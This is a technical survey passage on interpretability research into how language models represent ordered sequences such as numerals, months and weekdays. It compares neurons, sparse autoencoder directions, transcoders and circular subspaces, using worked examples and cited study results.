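The most informative test with isolated tokens compares the neuron's responses to tokens at the same position in different sequences, such as "6", "sixth", "June" and "F". If the neuron represents position or a periodic code, its response to numerals should predict its response to months. If it responds to both because of superposition or by accident, there is no reason to expect this, since the number and month features could be unrelated.

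*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word form. "June" and "sixth" are therefore better test items than "March" and "second".

Researchers should also test whether later layers treat numbers and months alike by raising the neuron's activation in number prompts and month prompts and comparing the answers. They cannot tell from the neuron's direct output, because its write vector is the same in every prompt. In the two-neuron example, raising neuron A by 1 increases the apparent strength of both features by 0.5, so a number prompt would also produce a false month signal. If the neuron instead represents position, both answers should move towards the same position, such as "3" in one prompt and "March" in the other.

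The table gives the most likely result under each explanation.

| Test | Superposition | Position | Periodic code | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of numerals and months | no necessary pattern | peaks at "2" and "February" only | peaks at "2", "12", "22", "February" and "December" | no necessary pattern |
| Matched positions | numerals do not predict months | same response in every sequence | same response for the same remainder | numerals do not predict months |
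| Unrelated text | several other responses | little response | little response | perhaps one or two other responses |
| Effect of raising the activation | false signs of the other feature | same change of position in each sequence | same change of remainder in each sequence | false signs of the other feature |
| Retraining | same grouping likely if the features are correlated | a similar neuron or direction returns | neurons with the same period return | grouping usually changes |

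A neuron can also fit two columns at once. A neuron that responded to position 2 in every sequence and also to "Johnny" would be polysemantic, but it would have only two features: a single abstract feature for position and another for the name. These unrelated features would share the neuron through either superposition or accident.

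## Separate directions for position and for kind of sequence

A neuron is one direction in a layer's activation space, so even if every neuron that responds to "February" also responds to "2", some other direction could represent only the month or only position 2. Gould and colleagues looked for such directions in Pythia-1.4B and found that the model largely separates an item's position from its kind of sequence. The separation works best for numerals, less well for months, and poorly for weekdays and letters.

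### A position part and a kind part

The analysis starts from the vector that a token has after the first MLP layer. Gould and colleagues propose that the vector for the item at position *p* in a sequence of kind *k* is roughly a sum of two parts:

*v*(*p*, *k*) ≈ *P*(*p*) + *K*(*k*)

"February" is then *P*(2) + *K*(month), and "second" is *P*(2) + *K*(ordinal). This resembles the earlier formula for one neuron's activation, but each term is now a vector, and no term depends on a particular combination of position and kind.

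To find the two parts, the researchers trained two linear maps, one for position and one for kind. For the training pair "third" and "Monday", the position map acts on "third" and the kind map acts on "Monday". Training adjusts both maps until the sum of their outputs decodes as "Wednesday", the weekday with position 3. The trained maps gave the right item for every held-out pair.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Vectors in Pythia-1.4B have 2,048 entries, but the eight sequences contain only 294 items. If the items' vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to any target. Training could therefore assign "February" and "second" the same code for position 2 even if their original vectors had nothing in common. If the items in the held-out pairs had appeared in training as parts of other pairs, these codes would be enough to pass the test.

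Roman numerals are a harder test because they were not among the eight sequences. The decoding also worked on them, which arbitrary codes for individual items would not explain.

The researchers also passed the combined vectors through the successor head, which should turn the vector for "Wednesday" into "Thursday". This worked for 90% of held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral cases. The combined vectors for Roman numerals may lack something the head uses. Decoding can succeed without it, because decoding only requires the vector to be closer to the right item than to the others. The head may also be bad at Roman numerals in general, partly because "V" and "X" are letters too. Running it on the unmodified vectors for Roman numerals would show which explanation is right.

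Even if the sum were exact, a neuron that reads it could still mix the two parts. The dot product with a read vector *r* is

*r* · *v*(*p*, *k*) = *r* · *P*(*p*) + *r* · *K*(*k*)

Suppose *r* · *P*(2) is 3, *r* · *K*(month) is 1, all the other products are 0, and the neuron is a ReLU with *b* = −2. Its activation is 1 on "2" and "second", 2 on "February", and 0 on "March". A list of its top examples might show only "February", although the neuron responds to position 2 in every sequence. A direction that reads position alone must have the same dot product with every kind part. A space of 2,048 dimensions has plenty of room for such a direction, but training doesn't necessarily align a neuron with it.

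### Evidence from other models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports preliminary results on successor heads in an 18-layer model. For each attention head, the researchers computed a table of how strongly each sequence item, as input, raises each other item as output. In the best successor head, the correct next item ranked first for about 80% of inputs. Items at the same position as the correct one, but in other sequences, ranked close behind. For "1", the high-ranking items included "two", "second" and "February" as well as the correct "2".

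The researchers then used independent component analysis, a method that rebuilds many tables from a few common patterns. One pattern moved every item to the next position but partly lost the kind of sequence. Another kept a broad kind but lost the position, turning any English number word or numeral into a nearly even mix of small numerals, number words and ordinals. These patterns fit the idea that a token's vector has separate parts for position and kind, but the evidence is indirect because they describe what attention heads do to tokens rather than how the vectors are built.

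*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) seems to contradict this. Singh studied Qwen2.5-1.5B on the digits 0 to 9, the months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", training a linear probe for each set to predict an item's rank. At every layer, the cosine similarity between any two probes' directions was below 0.2 in absolute value. Singh concludes that each set has its own axis and that the model has no general direction for order.

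Two probes can have a low cosine similarity even when digits and months share a direction for position. Let *s*, *d*₁ and *d*₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, where *s* is shared by digits and months, *d*₁ is specific to digits and *d*₂ is specific to months. Suppose the digit at position *p* has the vector *p*(*s* + 2*d*₁) and the month at position *p* has the vector *p*(*s* + 2*d*₂). The simplest probe for digits points along *s* + 2*d*₁ and the simplest probe for months points along *s* + 2*d*₂, so their cosine similarity is only 0.2. The digit probe still puts the months in the correct order, because projecting the month at position *p* onto the probe's direction gives *p*/√5, which increases with *p*.

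Applying one sequence's probe to another is therefore more informative than comparing the angles between probes. Singh's probes are also uncertain, since each was trained on at most about a dozen items. In some middle layers, the digit probe did worse than guessing the average rank, probably because the vector for "0" is far from the others. Months form a cycle, so a straight line fits them poorly.

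*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes based on sines and cosines instead of straight lines. These probes, designed for numbers, also decoded weekdays, months and similar data with high accuracy in every model tested. The researchers predicted each item from a probe fitted to the others, so each weekday probe was fitted to only six examples. Because they fitted separate probes to each type of data, the result suggests that numbers and weekdays have the same format, but not that they share directions.

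### Ten directions for the last digit

To test whether the position part contains simpler parts, Gould and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 directions. Ten of these corresponded to the ten possible last digits. On average, the direction for a digit was the most important of the 512 for 58.5% of the tokens in that digit's class, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

An SAE's directions can depend on its training penalties as well as on the model. The researchers therefore also trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of numerals and compared its ten directions with the SAE's ten. The average cosine similarity was about 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Because the SAE is trained to reconstruct vectors and the probe to classify them, their agreement suggests that both found something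 in the model. The agreement is only partial, since at 45 degrees half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

The researchers then tested the probe on items from sequences it had not seen, using each item's position as its number, so "June" counted as 6. The probe gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 items. This test rules out the explanation that the layer merely represents written digits, because "June" contains none. The earlier tests of single neurons on numerals could not rule that out.

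The eight failures include January, December and three weekdays. December is the twelfth month, so the probe should assign it to 2, along with February. Little in ordinary text would lead a model to group those two months, except dates written as 12/25. December and January are at opposite ends of the list but adjacent in the cycle of months. If the model represents that cycle as well, this could shift the two months away from the positions a decimal code gives them.

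If the model counted weekdays from Sunday, Monday would be 2, and a probe scored with Monday as 1 would be wrong on every weekday. The probe was wrong on only three, so the model seems not to use either numbering consistently. The later experiments on Llama were also inconclusive about which day the model treats as the first of the week.

### Changing a month by adding and subtracting

Gould and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by editing the vectors and checking the successor head's output. For example, to turn "February" into "May", they would subtract the direction for 2, add the direction for 5, and pass the result through the head. The edit succeeds if the head now favours "June".

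When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits succeeded 89% of the time for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. A successful edit changes the position but not the kind of sequence, since the head still produces a month. This is better evidence for separate parts than the decoding tests are, because the edited vector has to work in a component of the model that the researchers did not train.

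The head's bias towards later items works against edits to a smaller digit. Subtracting one direction probably does not remove all the information about the original item. If some information about "September" remains after an edit towards "March", the head will still favour months after September, so "April" will score poorly.

The method failed on weekdays, which is unsurprising given the probe's mistakes, and on letters. It would be odd for a model to represent the last digit of a letter's position, because people rarely number the alphabet. A model can continue "A B C" by learning which letter follows which, without representing that "L" is twelfth. So these directions appear to belong to a decimal code for numbers that months partly share, rather than a universal code for position.

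### SAE directions that also mix sequences

Gould and colleagues trained their SAE to study numbers and similar tokens. SAEs trained on ordinary text often have directions that seem to mix sequences, much as neurons do. Neuronpedia describes one direction in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small as "ordinal numbers and date/time formats". Its description of another direction from the same SAE covers dates and other numbers that express time, including ordinals in phrases like "12th season". GPT-4 Turbo wrote both descriptions. Neither page has a score or example activations, so the descriptions could mix sequences even if the directions don't.

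The tokens that a direction promotes can help to interpret it. One direction in the residual stream at layer 8 most strongly promotes "th", "rd", "ths", "nd" and "teenth", and "fourth" is also in the top ten. It may simply mark places where an ordinal ending is likely to come next, as in "the 19th century". GPT-3.5 Turbo's description on Neuronpedia covers both numerical rankings or progressions and historical events or timelines. These sound like two concepts, but historical writing is full of phrases with ordinals, which would explain the second half of the description. The direction is active on about one token in 660.

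Other directions are narrower. According to Neuronpedia, one in layer 7 responds to an ordinal followed by a month, as in "4th July", which combines two sequences into the single concept of a date in this format. A direction in layer 4 seems to respond to "Thursday" followed by the day of the month, though Neuronpedia also describes it as responding to references to particular days, especially Thursday. This direction would help find Thursdays, but not weekdays in general or position 4.

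The size of the dictionary (the number of directions the SAE can learn) affects which of these a researcher finds. Consider positions 1 to 7 in the eight sequences, a total of 56 items, and suppose that the position and kind parts are perpendicular and each have length 1. An SAE could rebuild the items in two ways:

| | Directions needed | Directions active on "February" | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
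| Separate position and kind | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One direction per item | 56 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

An SAE can rebuild "February" perfectly from a position direction and a kind direction, or from a single direction for "February". Its training also penalises the sum of the directions' strengths. If the dictionary is large enough, this penalty favours a separate direction for each item, even though the model in this example uses a position part and a kind part. A larger dictionary could therefore hide the shared position part by splitting it across 56 directions.

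The SAE has fewer than 15 directions available for these items, so it has to merge some of them. Months and ordinals often occur together in dates, so a single direction for both would use fewer directions and add little reconstruction error. We would expect such a merger to produce a description like "ordinal numbers and date/time formats". The layer 8 direction comes from an SAE with 12,288 directions, one of a series that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small to study splitting. Running the same dates through SAEs of several sizes would show whether the direction separates into one for ordinals and another for timelines.

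The directions an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Anthropic found few directions specific to biological weapons in an SAE with 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data produced more specific ones. An SAE trained on many calendars and timetables would similarly be more likely to have separate directions for individual months. If an SAE has no February direction, that is only weak evidence that the language model lacks one.

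### Transcoders on "greater than"

If learned directions can also be mixed, they may not describe a model better than its neurons do. Many comparisons of the two use a transcoder, a network that approximates an MLP layer's output. It takes the layer's input, activates a few of its many learned features and adds up their write vectors. A transcoder therefore replaces a step of the computation, unlike an SAE, which only reconstructs an activation.

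*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) revisits the task of predicting a later year, which Hanna and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. The researchers ranked the transcoder's features in MLP 10 by how much their activations varied across 100 start years, ranked the layer's neurons the same way, and in each case set all but the top *k* to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. The most variable features responded to start years in a certain range and made the model more likely to predict years after that range.

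The transcoder lost its lead at the 24th feature, which raised all years equally and caused a sharp drop. Removing that feature reversed the drop, but the transcoder still did not match the original model. Ranking by variation may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage, since a neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a less tidy picture of the same task. Its cross-layer transcoder has 589,824 features, and each can write to its own layer and all later ones. About 79 features were active at a time, and the transcoder reached 59% token accuracy. The researchers selected features by their influence on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then varied the start year. These are some of the features they describe:

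| Feature | Start years where it has an effect | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little difference between them | mainly those above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 | those close to 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low years |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | mainly those ending in 1 | those ending in 2 |

Feature 425104 raises "62" even when the start year is 90. Goodfire calls this puzzling, but a single feature cannot do the comparison alone, because its write vectors are fixed, like a neuron's. Feature 402486 works against the task. The researchers conclude that the features are somewhat less clean than the neurons in the original study, and that some look like lookups for special cases rather than parts of a comparison.

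Feature 399423 makes even years more likely after odd ones. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as one abstract feature for opposition, but it could equally be polysemantic, with parity and phrases like "pros and cons" as unrelated concepts. Goodfire thought of the abstraction after seeing the examples, so the interpretation needs the same kind of check as a proposed position neuron. We could test whether the feature also responds before "night" in "day and night", and before an odd number when the context requires a change from even to odd.

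The messiness may partly come from using a single prompt. A feature that responds only to the start year 11 would rank highly on a prompt about 1711 but poorly in an average over 100 start years. Goodfire acknowledges that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner result.

### Neurons as a fair alternative

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with SAE directions put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the write vectors have already mixed the neurons together. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there is little reason for a concept to line up with one of them. The neurons' own activations are a better basis for comparison.

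They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they chose units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 others. They replaced every unit outside the selection with its average and computed

faithfulness = (*m*(selection) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(none))

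where *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "none" means that every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the selected units reproduce the model's whole preference. They also removed the selected units and kept the others, to check that the preference disappeared.

Far fewer neurons than output coordinates were needed, by a factor of about 100. SAE directions still did somewhat better until the researchers changed how they chose the units. Their first method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging over intermediate activations, which can be noisy in a deep model. The second, RelP, treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the current input and multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the resulting gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the gap with SAEs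 closed. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues examined 10,000 additions in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found neurons whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from all others. The best neuron for the digit 1 gave a higher score to a sum ending in 1 than to a sum ending in another digit 99.9% of the time. They also looked for neurons that separated sums by their remainder after division by numbers up to 9, and found them only for 2 and 5, which agrees with the periods that Feucht and colleagues report.

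Automatic descriptions of these neurons generally did not mention this role. For example, the negative activations of neuron 10436 in layer 28 contribute to sums ending in 7, but their description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents or history. Its positive activations are associated, less reliably, with sums ending in 6, and their description mentions days of the week. One quantity could explain the negative side, since the year and the sums both end in 7, but the connection between weekdays and sums ending in 6 is less clear. Separating the two signs makes this neuron easier to interpret without training any new directions, although the positive side may still mix two things.

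### Transcoder features that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features are close copies of neurons. They split each gated neuron into two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. When the activation is strong, the positive unit responds roughly to the direction *u* + *g* and the negative unit to *u* − *g*, where *u* and *g* are the neuron's up and gate vectors. They then searched 13 public transcoders for features whose read and write vectors both closely matched those of one unit.

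These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half of all feature activations in the later layers, and they were much rarer in early layers. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the other features. A feature that appears in only one run is unlikely to reflect something the language model itself represents.

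Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the neurons, but their figures for larger dictionaries give some reason for caution. With about a million features, 22,000 had a match in the other run, and 11,500 of those were not neuron features. Some of these could be real combinations of neurons, such as a position that several neurons represent together.

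A transcoder feature can also look more monosemantic than its neuron because it is inactive when the neuron responds weakly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the matching neuron. The neuron in the earlier example had activations of 10 on years in tables, 6 on month names and 4 on ordinals. A feature that reads the same direction with a cut-off at 7 would respond only to years in tables, so it would appear monosemantic. Consistent with this, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on an interpretability test that used only their strongest activations, but clearly worse when the examples came from the whole range.

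Transcoders reproduced an MLP layer's output more accurately than the layer's strongest neurons did with a trained linear correction. But replacing the layer with only those neurons and the correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

Transcoders have a clear advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the selected transcoder feature had its highest activation on the phrase itself, compared with close to zero for neurons. Yet the neurons distinguished the phrases from other text almost perfectly in a standard probing test, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, so a neuron can evidently help detect a phrase without responding to it most strongly. Researchers looking for a single direction for a phrase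 like "4th July" are therefore more likely to find it in a transcoder, though they can start with neurons if they are studying the last digit of a sum.

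## Sequences represented as circles and curves

SAEs and transcoders describe a model's state with one direction per feature. This suits a property that is either present or absent, but representing a month's place in the year may require a two-dimensional plane. If so, no single direction represents "month", and a method that finds one direction at a time will recover only pieces of the representation.

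### Groups of SAE directions that form a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to define such a feature, because any two one-dimensional features together also fill a plane. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, for example, while separate directions for dog breeds would never be active together. A circle cannot be split in either way. Each horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical coordinates, so they are not independent, and most of the circle's points lie far from any one straight line.

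Real data seldom fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. For the separability index, they rotated the plane to make its two coordinates as independent as possible, then measured how much dependence remained. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second.

The search had three steps:

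1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each activation vector from the directions in one group, leaving out all the others.
3. Find the directions along which the rebuilt vectors vary most (their principal components), and score the planes that these directions span.

In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group arranged the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 when the researchers combined two scores. When they combined the scores in a different way, the months fell to 105th, so the scores alone would not have picked them out. Mistral also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

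The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked the feature's overall strength, which changed the circle's radius, so the complete shape is closer to a cone.

### The twelve months by hand

An item at position *i* in a cycle of length *p* has the angle 2π*i*/*p*. For months, this is 30 degrees per month:

| Month | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
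| January | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| February | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| March | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| April | 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| May | 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| June | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| July | 210° | −0.87 | −0.50 |
| August | 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| September | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| October | 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| November | 330° | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| December | 360° | 1 | 0 |

Projecting the months onto the horizontal direction gives the cosine column, which has only seven different values. January has the same value as November, February as October, March as September, April as August, and May as July. The vertical direction separates all these pairs but gives the same value to others, such as January and May. No two months have both the same cosine and sine, so the two directions together separate all twelve.

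Projecting the months onto a tilted direction can avoid exact ties. At 7.5 degrees, all twelve projections differ, but they are out of calendar order (December, January, November, February, October and so on). The smallest gap between them is 0.07, while neighbouring months are 0.52 apart on the circle, so a little noise would again make some months hard to tell apart.

One direction can still detect a single month. On the direction at 60 degrees, February projects to 1, January and March to 0.87, and all other months to 0.5 or less. A neuron with a threshold of 0.9 would respond only to February.

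The same direction works poorly for changing a month. Adding it once to May gives a vector at 105 degrees, halfway between March and April. Adding it once to August gives the zero vector, which has no angle. No fixed vector can move every month forward by one, because the step from January to February is (−0.37, 0.37) and the step from July to August is (0.37, −0.37). Moving forward by one month requires rotating the plane by 30 degrees.

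### Changing the starting day or month

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral answered 125. Of the 49 weekday questions, Llama answered 29 correctly and Mistral 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so it can't use its circles for this task even though they are among the clearest in the study.

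In Llama and Mistral, the researchers edited the vector at the token naming the starting day or month. They set its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt that started with that other day or month.

The researchers also tried the plane that the SAE search had found for weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the intended new one, so a negative value means the edit worked. The SAE's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When they reused both in layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted circle 0.03. The SAE's plane was apparently more stable across layers.

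These edits show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they rotate the circle to get the answer. Editing August's angle would also change the answer if a later layer converted that angle into the number 8 and then added 6. Such a conversion would also explain why Feucht and colleagues found no circle of months at the point where Llama adds.

### The space between weekdays

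If the circle of weekdays represents time continuously, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Monday".

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it had little to do with time. Stating the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the researchers pushed "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

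The researchers also moved the weekday representation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the model's output tokens for weekdays, but some of it remained when the researchers excluded those tokens. When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the angle of one of the two days instead of pointing between them.

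The angles of the weekdays are therefore meaningful, but the angles in between may not be. The study did not test months.

### One circle per digit

A single circle represents a large range of numbers imprecisely, just as Llama's period-100 circle represents sums imprecisely. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* tested a separate circle for each decimal digit, which puts neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart. Probes for these circles recovered every digit of 91% of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for a single circle covering the whole number recovered less than 1% of numbers, and probes for other bases usually recovered less than 20%.

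Llama's addition mistakes are consistent with it representing each digit separately. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had one wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. A model that read its answer from a slightly noisy number line would mostly give wrong answers close to the correct sum.

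The researchers then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5 and turn 375 into 325. In prompts like "375 + 0 =", this produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. Editing the number's value along a line worked in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output. But exact success was uncommon even after the researchers made the edit 19 times larger, which suggests that Llama also represents the number in some other form.

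*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends this to other models and to ordered words. The number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families had the same 63 strongest frequencies. In each of six models, the sine-wave probes mentioned earlier identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months, but only 5 to 8 of the words "one" to "ten".

All the errors on weekdays and months fell on the first item, Monday or January. Reversing the lists moved the errors to Sunday and December, so the probe caused them, not the models. The probe's frequencies are also fitted to the data, so its success does not show that the models represent months with a period of 12. Part of a very long wave is almost straight, so the probe could also fit a straight line.

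### Periods that no probe can read

A strong periodic pattern in a set of vectors does not guarantee that a later layer can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) proves this for numbers. In a simplified version of its example, each number is represented by its last digit plus *B* times its tens digit. If *B* is 0, then 2, 12 and 22 all become 2, and the last digit is easy to read. If *B* is 1, then 3, 12 and 21 all become 3, although their last digits differ. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on the average value for each last digit.

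Fu and colleagues found the same discrepancy in trained models. They trained several types of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text, and all developed strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. They then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored 85 on the transformer but about 0 on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

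When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the periodic patterns survived but the probe's score fell to chance. The patterns can therefore arise just because some numbers are more common than others. When each training sequence contained only one number, the score was 45, so the words around a number provide much of the useful information.

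Probes identified remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 with near-chance accuracy, even in the good models. Number embeddings therefore provide no existing cycle of seven that a model could reuse to represent weekdays. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays also have visible patterns that a probe cannot read.

### When a line, a circle and a set of periods agree

In Singh's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between an item's rank and its position along a principal component was about 0.81 for digits. For months it was only 0.41, lower than for the size adjectives. Singh attributes the low correlation to the cyclic order of the months.

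These correlations are weaker evidence about shape than they seem. If the months formed a perfect circle, projecting them onto a line through it would give a correlation with rank between 0 and 0.79, depending on the line's direction. The observed 0.41 fits a circle, but also a noisy line. A high correlation does not rule out a circle either, because ten digits spaced evenly around one could reach 0.80, almost the figure that Singh found.

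Pairs of months can distinguish the shapes better. The next table gives the distance between the months in each pair on a line, on a circle of months, and on the circles that make up a decimal code.

| Pair | Line | Circle of 12 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | 1 step | 30° | 36° | 72° | 180° |
| December and January | 11 steps | 30° | 36° | 72° | 180° |
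| February and December | 10 steps | 60° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| February and August | 6 steps | 180° | 144° | 72° | 0° |

Within a short stretch such as March to May, the months fall in the same order on the line, the circle of period 12 and the circle of period 10. Comparing December with January shows whether the sequence wraps around, but it hardly distinguishes period 12 from period 10. Comparing February with December distinguishes them, because those two months coincide on all three decimal circles but not on the circle of period 12.

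More than one description can fit the same vectors. A sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe may recover an item's rank from a set of circles. A model may also represent a sequence differently at different tokens. Llama, for example, seems to use a circle at the month's name and a decimal code at the end of the question.

### Circles from the statistics of text

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circular arrangement of months in language models to how often words occur near each other. They show that for two months, this frequency depends mainly on the interval between them. After adjusting for how common each word is, January appears with February about as often as June does with July.

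Each row in a table of these associations is the row above it shifted by one month. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on its neighbours, preserve the strongest patterns. The strongest wave completes one cycle a year, and its sine and cosine form the circle. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them.

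Faster waves are present too. If the association between two items fades exponentially with distance, the wave with *n* cycles per year has an amplitude of

*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

where σ is the distance over which the association fades, measured in half-years. The formula is exact only for a cycle with very many items. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large.

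Because of these extra waves, ablating only the main circle could leave the model with enough information to identify the month. The second wave repeats every six months, so January and July have the same position in its cycle. The third repeats every four months, so January and May have the same position. Together the two waves identify every month, because no two months share a position in both cycles.

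Karkada and colleagues removed all cases of months appearing together from the statistics for Wikipedia, and the embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle (leaving out the ambiguous "May"). Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supplied the missing information. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises the theory to other symmetries. The generalised theory gives a circle for months and the circle of fifths for musical chords.

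Whether a network represents a cyclic sequence as a circle depends partly on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. The features formed a circle in networks with fewer than six dimensions, pairs of opposite directions in those with six to ten, and twelve perpendicular directions in those with twelve. A network with enough dimensions could therefore, in principle, give February a direction perpendicular to those of the other months, and describing "month" would then take twelve directions instead of two.

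Simple word embeddings contain the circle even though they do no calendar arithmetic, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

### How an SAE covers a circle

An SAE can only add its directions, not subtract them, so it needs at least three to cover a circle. Engels and colleagues argue that it will usually learn more, because the sparsity penalty discourages it from combining several directions for each point. The effect is easy to calculate for twelve months on a circle of radius 1, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around it:

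| Directions | Active for each month | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 1 or 2 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 |

Going from three directions to six lowers the penalty much more than going from six to twelve, so an SAE with many other things to represent might learn only about six. With directions at the even months, "January" would activate the December and February directions equally. Someone reading the examples that activate the February direction would find January, February and March, and might label it "late winter". Finding six or twelve directions would not show that the model itself has that many separate features.

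The last-digit directions that Engels and colleagues cite from the work on successor heads could also be ten points on a circle of period 10. If so, the directions for neighbouring digits should have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and those for digits five apart should be opposite. Grouping directions by similarity can still recover the circle, because each direction is similar to its neighbours.

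### Reporting and testing a subspace

A useful report on a circle or curve includes the layer and token, a set of directions that span the subspace, the coordinates of every item in it, and the method used to remove the effect of context. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text shifts all seven weekdays together, which can obscure the circle. In ordinary web text, the points for a single weekday were spread over 0.65 times the circle's radius, but subtracting the average of the seven weekdays in the same context reduced this to 0.23.

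*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text.

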